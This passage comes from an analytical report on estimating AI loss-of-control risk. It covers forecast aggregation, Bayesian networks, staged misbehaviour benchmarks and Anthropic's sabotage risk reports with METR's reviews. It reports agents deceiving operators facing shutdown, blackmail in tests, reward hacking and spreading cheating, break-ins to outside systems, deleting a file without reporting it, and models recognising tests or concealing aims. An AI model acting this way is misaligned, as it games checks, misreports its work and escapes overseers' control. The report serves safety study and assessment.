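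Bates found the same lopsided pattern in the survey answers. More than half of the synthetic risk forecasts were below 3%, about a third were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do. On this view, the average matters less than questions such as whether it will be easy to align AI with human aims.

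The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is about 9.7%, six times as high. Critics accept that the distribution is informative but reject the geometric mean as a way to combine possible worlds.

Two biased coins illustrate why the arithmetic mean can be the right way to combine estimates. One coin lands heads 1% of the time and the other 49%. If someone picks a coin at random before each of 1,000 tosses, about 250 tosses land heads, so the probability of heads is 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Suppose a bet pays $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails. At 25% it gains $5 a toss on average, but a person who believed the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 a toss and would refuse it.

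The hidden-factor example gives a more extreme result. Among 1,000 companies in that position, 300 would have the hidden factor and about 197 would lose control of their systems. Taking the geometric mean of the odds over the two kinds of company gives a probability of about 0.02%, or less than one expected loss of control among the 1,000.

Bates defends the geometric mean roughly on the grounds that the survey collected forecasters' opinions, but says that the full distribution matters more than any average. As a compromise, one critic suggested pooling the forecasters' answers for each step with the geometric mean, then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. Deciding whether to release a model requires that final arithmetic step, because the decision-maker doesn't know which possible world is the real one and wants the overall chance of a disaster.

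The synthetic forecasts also combine answers from different people, such as an optimist's estimate of how hard alignment is and a pessimist's estimate of how far a failure would spread. This makes the steps independent even if each respondent's answers were correlated. SaferAI's simulation avoids this by taking all the answers in each draw from a single expert.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow runs from a fact to another that depends on it. Every node has a table giving its probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. SaferAI uses a simple Bayesian network to represent its chain of attack stages. The network gives the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not other quantities, such as how success at one stage changes the probability of success at another.

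In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using networks to decide whether a system has crossed a limit. They reviewed the limits that AI companies set for cyber risk and found that most describe an ability, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets, with little connection to measured harm. Magic came closer to a numerical limit by setting one at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative limits so that people can see a system approaching them. They illustrate the approach with phishing, dividing AI's effect into parts such as more convincing messages, better targeting and greater volume, and setting countermeasures against them.

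For estimating loss-of-control risk, a network is useful mainly because it can include a hidden factor. In the example with four links, the assessor adds a node for "the model is more able and deceptive than it appears in tests" and draws an arrow from it to each link. This requires nine probabilities, one for the hidden factor and two for each link.

The assessor can then add evidence. Suppose an audit of the model's internal workings raises a warning for 80% of models with the hidden factor and 10% of models without it. If it raises a warning, the chance of the hidden factor rises from 30% to 77%, and the risk of losing control rises from 20% to 51%. If it raises no warning, the chance of the hidden factor falls to 9% and the risk to 6%. An assessor who had multiplied four independent figures to get 0.8% could use the audit only by adjusting each figure by hand.

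The network's answers are only as reliable as the probabilities in its tables, and for loss of control most of these would come from judgement. The tables also grow quickly. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues also point out in their workshop paper that arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. For example, security staff who notice an agent probing their computer systems will tighten their controls, and the agent may then change its approach. To represent this exchange, an assessor would have to add a separate set of nodes for each stage.

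### Bands instead of single values

Wisakanto and colleagues, whose probabilistic risk assessment for AI came up earlier as a three-factor version of the chain, use the formula

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

For loss of control, the system itself would do the misusing, and the last factor would cover both failed safeguards and failed recovery. Wisakanto and colleagues combine a likelihood band, such as 1% to 10%, with a severity band to assign one of ten risk levels. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar practice in the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

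Bands avoid false precision, but they widen when an assessor multiplies them. Suppose the chance that the capability exists is between 10% and 100%, and the other two factors are each between 1% and 10%. The product is then between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range. The assessor has to report all three bands in that range or judge which one is most likely.

Using probability bands removes some disagreements. Bates's 1.6% and the critics' 9.7% both fall between 1% and 10%. Carlsmith's change from 5% to more than 10% is proportionally smaller than that gap, but it moves his estimate up a band because it crosses a boundary. The dependence problem remains, since 0.8% and 20% are two bands apart.

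Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that assessors should keep several risk models with different assumptions and compare them, as weather forecasters do. Assessors can be more confident in an estimate when the models agree, and can learn which assumption matters when they differ. For the four links, an assessor would calculate the risk once with independent links and once with a plausible hidden factor. A company with a 1% limit would meet it in the first calculation, but the second would give 20%, twenty times the limit. The workshop paper recommends using cautious assumptions and upper-end estimates to decide whether a system has crossed a limit, so the company would use the 20% figure here.

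## Estimating whether a capable system would try

In the four-link example, a hidden fact about the model raised the estimated risk from 0.8% to 20%. That fact concerned both the model's ability and its disposition. Capability scores don't measure disposition, so the assessor needs another source for P(A | C), the probability that a capable system attempts the harmful course.

An assessor has five options: assume the system will try, count how often it misbehaves in staged tests, argue from its training and earlier models, use the deployment record, or ask experts how likely it is to have hidden harmful goals.

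Whichever option the assessor picks has to cover two reasons a system might make an attempt. An agent stuck on a task may break a limit to finish it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A system might also have aims of its own and conceal them until it has a good chance of success. Such a system would behave well whenever it thought somebody was checking, so a low rate of rule-breaking in tests is much better evidence about stuck agents than about concealed aims.

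### Assuming that the system will try

The fault tree for the escaped coding agent put the chance of an attempt at 1% over the year. Setting it to 100% raises the chance that a copy is still running after thirty days from about 0.03% to 2.9%. With that assumption, the assessor doesn't need a theory of the model's goals and can measure the safeguards directly in a control evaluation, where one team plays the hostile agent, or has a model play it, and another team tries to stop it.

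The 2.9% assumes only one attempt, so it is not a worst case. If the agent tried 100 times during the year and each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, the probability that at least one copy survived would be about 95%. A company that caught the first attempt would presumably change something, so the true probability depends on whether the company notices.

Assuming that a capable model will try to escape gives the same risk estimate for every equally capable model. A company with a 1% limit would exceed it both with a model that attempts an escape once in ten runs and with one that does so once in ten million. The estimate then depends entirely on the safeguards, and it will be too low if the team attacking them in tests is less inventive than the model.

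### Counting misbehaviour in staged tests

Staged tests put a model in an invented workplace and record what it does. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 scenarios, one for each pairing of seven industries with five threats to the agent, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of access to data. The agent has an inbox and two or three simple tasks. While doing them, it comes across the threat and an opportunity to act improperly, such as by deceiving its operators or bypassing a control. The instructions mention neither, to make the test hard to recognise. The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times on every scenario, or 875 runs per model, and had another AI model judge the results. They then repeated the runs without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either.

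| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Misbehaviour almost disappears without a threat or an opportunity, so its rate in real use depends on how often real work contains them. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 contains both, 1 in 100 contains only a threat, 1 in 100 contains only an opportunity, and the rest contain neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then misbehave in about 1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in about 0.07%. These shares are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones by sampling its own logs.

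The judge is another source of error. On a sample of 105 responses, it agreed with a human expert well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it often misclassified neutral phrases as malicious. These errors matter most for the models with the lowest rates, because the 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about two runs.

Other tests measure *reward hacking*, or cheating, in which an agent completes a task by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store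 of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to be chance.

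Instructions can change these rates substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but it rose in four of the models, and some of it shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025), the goals in the system prompt strongly influenced how often GPT-5 deceived people. Letting models abort a task also helps. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible tasks in which this option cut cheating from 54% to 9%.

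The measured rate of cheating also depends on who checks for it. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench and in 3.4% of successful runs in another sample, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs under the baseline instructions. The audits covered different models, so the auditors don't account for all of the difference. But NIST, the US standards agency, describes its cheating figures as what its current tool detects. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to find runs in which a model left the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and treats the rates as lower bounds.

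### Does cheating predict an attempt to escape?

Gray Swan files its cheating benchmark under "Loss of control". In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the claim behind this classification, that a model's shortcuts on small tasks are a warning about higher-stakes settings.

Some evidence links cheating to more serious misbehaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face began as cheating, when the agents left their test environment to look for ways to fool its automatic scorer. Faisal also reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 model-written tasks and reports that cheating on low-stakes tasks carries over to high-stakes tasks that were absent from training. Gray Swan and Zhang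 and colleagues tested different versions of the models, but both found the lowest rates in models from OpenAI and Anthropic and the highest in models from Google and xAI.

This makes the cheating rate useful for ranking models, but turning it into a probability of escape is much harder, because models from the same developer can look very different on two tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of coding tasks. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever misbehaved in AM-Bench. A model that cheats on a badly designed coding task may only be treating a passing score as the goal. Deceiving an operator about a shutdown requires it to disregard the operator's interests, and copying itself to an outside server also requires a reason to want a copy there.

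GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is good evidence that it rarely breaks limits to finish a job. A low cheating rate is weaker evidence about a model with concealed aims, which would have good reason not to cheat on small tasks. An assessor could use cheating rates to estimate the probability that a model would try to leave the company's network to finish a job, after allowing for how seldom shortcuts involve leaving it, but would need a separate estimate for attempts driven by concealed aims.

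### What zero incidents can rule out

Testers often see no escape attempts. Suppose a company stages 300 opportunities to escape and the agent takes none of them. If the agent's true rate of attempts were 1% per run, the chance of seeing no attempts in 300 runs would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n runs with no attempts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

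If the company's agents do 10,000 runs a year, and each run offers the same opportunity, a rate of 1% would still mean 100 attempts a year. The 300 clean tests therefore don't rule out the assumption that the system will certainly try. To show that the chance of any attempt in a year is below 1%, the company would need to show that the rate is below about one in a million per run, which would take about three million clean tests.

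An assessor who needs a single value could use the upper limit, but it overstates the likely rate. Another convention is to treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test, which gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2), here 0.33%. An assessor who thought beforehand that tiny rates were far more likely would get a much lower figure from the same 300 runs. The test rules out high rates, but the choice among the remaining ones depends on the assessor's prior view.

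The 3/n rule assumes independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each, and the agent behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario. The evidence is then closer to 30 clean tests than 300, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. If the judge detects only half of all attempts, 300 clean independent runs count as only 150, and the limit doubles from 1% to 2%.

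GPT-5.5 didn't misbehave in any of the 875 AM-Bench runs with neither threat nor opportunity, which is consistent with a misbehavior rate of up to 0.34%. These ordinary runs made up almost all the work in the invented mix, so using 0.34% instead of zero raises the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 0.07% to about 0.4%.

A model that doesn't cheat on one kind of task may also still cheat on another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 coding problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass, and showed it a teammate's successful cheat. The model reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. With no cheating in 84 runs, the upper limit on the cheating rate is about 3.5%, which is compatible with Gray Swan's interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for the same model on other tasks.

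### Arguing from training and earlier models

Testing a new model takes time, so an assessor may start from how its predecessors behaved and how its developer trained it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If that is right, years of experience with a family of models are relevant to assessing the newest one. Anthropic's risk reports use this kind of argument.

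In three AM-Bench comparisons, the more capable models misbehaved less often. GPT-5.5 misbehaved about a third as often as GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 far less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model had a misbehaviour rate of 12.5%, the mid-sized one 14.3% and the smallest 18.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall between versions to better alignment training.

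An earlier model with no realistic chance of staying outside the company's network had little reason to try, whatever its aims. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a successor with a realistic chance would behave. Falling rates of misbehavior in tests could also mean that newer models are better at recognizing tests.

Good behaviour during training is weaker evidence of how a model will act afterwards if the model understands what training does to it. A model with bad goals might behave well in training so that its developers leave those goals alone.

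Details of the training are still useful evidence. If models that learn to cheat in training tend to behave worse elsewhere, an assessor should ask how often the training tasks rewarded cheating and how the developer responded when it found out. Delaney and colleagues list four types of evidence about motive that a developer should report: cheating incidents, honeypot tests (staged chances to misbehave), logs of observed misbehaviour and studies of the model's internal workings. These studies are especially useful for detecting concealed aims because they don't depend on the model revealing them.

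### Using the record of deployment

Deployment provides far more runs than any test, and its scenarios are real. A company whose agents have completed 10,000 runs without a known attempt can put the rate of attempts below 0.03%, a much tighter bound than 300 staged runs allow.

But if the attempt rate is at the upper limit of 3/n after a clean year of n runs, the next n runs will contain three attempts on average, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Using the average estimate instead of the upper limit, with all rates treated as equally likely beforehand, gives a 50% chance of at least one attempt in the next n runs. A clean record can make next year's estimate small only if the record is much longer than the period being forecast, or if the assessor already believed that the rate was tiny.

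Monitors also miss some attempts. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, puts the monitors' catch rate above 80% in artificial scenarios. At 80%, the 10,000 clean runs provide as much evidence as 8,000 clean runs with a perfect monitor. The catch rate could be much lower for an agent that conceals its attempts, and Bouke points out that concealment biases the estimated attempt rate downwards.

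Public reports already document misbehaviour by AI systems. The METR assessment analysed 44 documented incidents. Stokel-Walker reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a search of more than 180,000 transcripts that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, which found 698 credible cases of scheming or closely related behaviour.

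The share of about 0.4% (698 of 180,000) does not measure propensity. People post transcripts when something strange happens, which inflates the share, and they can post only what they noticed, which reduces it. Most of the conversations also gave the model no chance to do serious harm. The trend may be more informative than the level, because OraCore reports that cases rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour. However, new agent software also gave models more opportunities to misbehave over those months.

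A deployment record describes only the model that produced it, under the permissions it had at the time. If the company gives next month's model access to the servers that store its own weights, the old record contains no runs with that access. A system with concealed aims might have behaved perfectly for a year because it never had such an opportunity.

### Asking experts about hidden goals

Concealed aims leave little trace in tests or logs, so an assessor who wants to include them has to start with someone's judgement of how likely they are. Joseph Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to the premise that systems free of unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than power-seeking systems that are still attractive to deploy, and the bowtie study gave 20% to an AI that hides its aims. These estimates are close to what an assessor needs, but they concern advanced AI over decades rather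 than one particular model.

Whatever the prior, test results should change it. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has a hidden harmful disposition at 10%, and suppose that harmless models always pass the test. If harmful models pass 80% of the time, because they usually recognise the test and behave, the chance that a model which passes is harmful is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 8%

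The test barely changes the estimate. If harmful models pass only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives about 2%. How much a pass lowers the estimate therefore depends on how often a harmful model would fail, which nobody can measure without harmful models to test. Researchers can build some by training models to hide a bad goal, but a planted goal may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

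Repeating the test helps only if each repetition gives a harmful model another chance to fail. If a harmful model has an independent 80% chance of passing each time, five passes lower the estimated probability that the model is harmful from 10% to about 3.5%. But if 80% of harmful models always recognise this type of test and pass it, and the other 20% never do, the estimate stays at about 8% however many times the model passes.

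To turn this 8% into P(A | C), the assessor also needs the chance that a model with a harmful disposition would act on it during the period. If that chance is one in two over a year, 8% becomes 4%. The assessor then adds the chance that a model without a harmful disposition breaks out while trying to finish a task. The 4% is four times the 1% that the fault tree assumed, and it depends almost entirely on the 10% prior, the 80% pass rate and the guess of one in two.

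### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also distorts measured rates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the testers measure 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, they measure 0.25%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. An assessor who knew the recognition rate could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests the model didn't recognise.

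It is unclear how often current models recognise tests. In experiments late in a capabilities-focused training run, OpenAI found that the model reasoned so elaborately about graders and tests that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. The correction in the last paragraph would then push the estimate in the wrong direction.

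Some models can identify the specific test they are taking. According to MIRI, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did this, then found and decoded the answers online. To keep models from recognising the test, AM-Bench hid its threats and opportunities in ordinary emails. Yet in 99.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, the written reasoning showed that the model had noticed the threat and the opportunity, understood that using the opportunity would be wrong, and explained its choice. A model acting like a conscientious employee would reason this way, but so would one that had spotted the set-up, so we can't tell from the near-zero misbehaviour rate which of the two was tested.

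Researchers have tried to stop models from recognising tests by using *steering vectors*, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Suppressing evaluation awareness in this way should reveal how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports a replication of Anthropic's experiments of this type on the open-weight model GLM-5. Vectors built from unrelated material, such as where books are placed, changed the rate of blackmail in the test as much as the vectors meant to suppress awareness. If misbehaviour rises after such an intervention, the cause may be the disturbance to the model's internal activity rather than reduced awareness of the test.

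Until testers have a better method, an assessor can get a range by calculating the estimate for two recognition rates, such as 20% and 95%. If recognition always suppresses misbehaviour, a measured rate of 0.25% gives estimates of about 0.3% and 5%.

### One model, many copies

A company may run a thousand copies of an agent at once. If each has a 0.1% chance of attempting an escape and the copies are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is about 63%. Bouke notes that without independence, this chance could be anywhere from 0.1%, the chance for a single copy, to 100%.

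Copies of a model vary less than human employees, who have different upbringings and different reasons for stealing from their employer. The copies have identical weights, and often the same instructions and tools, so they may all react in the same way if a software update breaks a tool they need or a misleading message reaches every inbox. In the extreme case, if each of a thousand copies has a 0.1% chance of making an attempt, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them make one at once and a 99.9% chance that none do.

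The expected number of attempts is one in both cases, but the risk is distributed differently. In the event tree for the escaped agent, 1,000 attempts put 145 copies outside the company and left 29 still running after thirty days. That calculation assumed that staff could deal with each copy as well as they would deal with one, but they almost certainly couldn't if 145 got out on the same afternoon. An assessor who counts any surviving copy as the event would get a lower probability from correlated copies, while one who counts only damage on a national scale might get a higher one.

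Agents can also influence each other directly. Vaid's 17 experiments used 20,111 agents on coding problems that included a faulty test. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. At that rate, a team of 16 independent agents would include about one cheater on average. But once a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated.

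Catching the first cheat didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheats to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

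Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates don't transfer to escape attempts. The cheating also didn't carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, the incident at Hugging Face shows that more serious behaviour can spread in a similar way. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their improvised message board.

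Testing agents one at a time can therefore underestimate propensity for a company that lets agents read each other's work. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. For the escaped coding agent, testers could stage the same opportunity in groups as large as the company's real teams, then count the groups in which any agent attempts an escape and how many others follow. If no agent attempted an escape in any of 300 groups, the same 1% limit as before would apply to the rate per group, but the test would take many times as many agent runs.

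## How developers' risk reports reach a verdict

When developers write risk reports, they have to judge their own models' propensities, using the same staged tests, training history and deployment records as an outside assessor. Anthropic has published the most detailed series of these reports. Each starts with evaluations and ends with a risk level, given as a phrase rather than a probability.

The early reports rate the risk of *sabotage*, in which an AI model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, two of which are close to loss of control. In one, a model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, like the escaped coding agent. In the other, a rogue copy persists inside the company. The remaining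 pathways include poor effort on safety research, hidden flaws in code and interference in government decisions.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

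Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 repeated the rating for Opus 4.6 and rated three other dangers. Of these, it rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

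### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 because capability scores had become hard to use. It had committed to writing such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective" judgements of capability. The report's argument has four claims.

The first is a prior expectation that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims that it pursues consistently and tries to hide. Anthropic first points to earlier models, which were widely used and showed no warning signs. It also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward seeking power. Since it had no precise definition of "narrow", it asked Opus 4.5 to score each task from 0 to 100 for how much the task might encourage power-seeking, and no task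 scored above 18. Finally, when its researchers tried to train misaligned models, small changes to normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment.

An earlier Claude model assigned the score of 18, and nobody knows what score would produce a power-seeking model. The training experiments mostly used earlier, weaker models than Opus 4.6, so applying their results to Opus 4.6 depends on a judgement that the models are similar enough. Anthropic says that the argument would not cover all its future models.

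The second claim rests more directly on measurement. Anthropic ran simulated scenarios, inspected the model's internal workings, monitored early use and arranged outside testing, and found no evidence of dangerous consistent aims. The third claim is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from that assessment. Test results on this claim were mixed. When told to, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. Anthropic called this concerning but judged that it did not undermine the other conclusions.

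These three claims fit the earlier calculation for a model that passes a test. The first gives the prior, the second is that the model passed, and the third is how often a harmful model would also pass. Most of the value of the clean assessment therefore depends on the third.

The fourth claim is that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would struggle to do ambitious harm under monitoring and security controls. Anthropic relies on those safeguards mainly for cases where a model takes on a dangerous aim only in narrow circumstances, which its tests are more likely to miss. It then estimates the strength of the mitigating factors for each of the eight pathways and judges, without a calculation, that the overall risk is very low but not negligible.

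### METR's review

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR graded each claim on its rigour, the information provided and whether METR agreed with it. METR agreed with the overall rating, although it found significant problems in the reasoning. It agreed with the second and fourth claims, mostly agreed with the first and was uncertain about the third.

METR's main doubt was about evaluation awareness. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without a deep analysis of how often the model recognised them or how that changed its behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected that there was more. Anthropic had never given a rough idea of what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim.

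If the third claim is uncertain, Anthropic's argument depends more on the prior expectation, and METR had doubts about that too. After seeing non-public information, METR thought that scale and training had changed too much since Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to provide strong assurance. Anthropic's argument focused on reinforcement learning, but METR pointed out that misalignment could also arise in other stages of training.

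METR's other major objection concerned the evidence for limits on what Opus 4.6 could do. This evidence was mainly a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR did not expect to detect worrying new abilities reliably. There were few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. Anthropic also told METR that the side-task experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. After learning this, METR was slightly less worried about the model's stealth but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

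METR nevertheless accepted the rating, partly on evidence outside Anthropic's argument. METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability.

That reassurance has since weakened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January. Anthropic did not find the incident until August, about half a year after it published the sabotage report. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, so the incident isn't evidence of a hidden aim. Still, it happened in Anthropic's own testing, and neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when they agreed on the rating.

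METR responded similarly to the February *Risk Report*'s section on automated research. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later. METR's endorsement of a rating is therefore weaker evidence for the developer's argument than it might seem.

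### Why "very low" became "low"

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Two weeks later it published its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers models up to 15 July and renames the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising its risk rating. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain of them.

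The incidents are poor evidence of how often misbehaviour happens. Anthropic found the first three in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the model could have reached the internet, or about one per 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The second rate is about ten thousand times the first, but it counts any action beyond the test's scope, while the first counts only break-ins. The British testers had also deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic had not reviewed the British transcripts when it published the August report.

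The incidents are better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the company missed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. The first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The search supports the claim that serious break-ins are rare, but it also shows that Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had not been catching them.

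A safeguard can also be missing where a risk report assumes it applies. Constantin reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Bioweapons are a different danger from sabotage, but the argument about sabotage also depends on safeguards covering the places where models work.

Saturated tests are a separate reason for caution. In February, Anthropic already wanted new ways to assess research ability as its existing methods saturated, and METR found that most of the autonomy tests had already saturated. By August, Axios reports, Anthropic's task tests no longer registered gains in capability. Saturated tests can't support the February claim that a model's weakness on long tasks limits the harm it can do. The August argument instead begins with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*,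 meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.

Other measures of research ability gave different results. In Mowshowitz's comparison, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far they could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of ordinary progress. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the substitution test, higher than its successor, Mythos 5, so small differences on that test may not mean much.

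Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research is a pace of AI progress twice what it was before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the threshold not yet met, but with less confidence than before. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's October estimate of the speed-up on well-defined tasks is consistent with either view, because its interval runs from below a doubling to above it.

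### The August argument as a product of terms

The August report comes closer to a formula than its predecessors. Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nothing prevents, and splits it into three parts:

risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The first part covers misalignment that arises by accident in training. Anthropic divides it into misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is *pervasive* (it appears across a wide range of situations) and unknown misalignment that is *context-dependent* (it appears only in narrow ones). Each kind contributes

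probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic gives verbal grades for most of these terms. The table adds invented numbers in brackets to show what a numerical version would need. In the table, harm means the chance of a catastrophe within a year if nothing stops the model.

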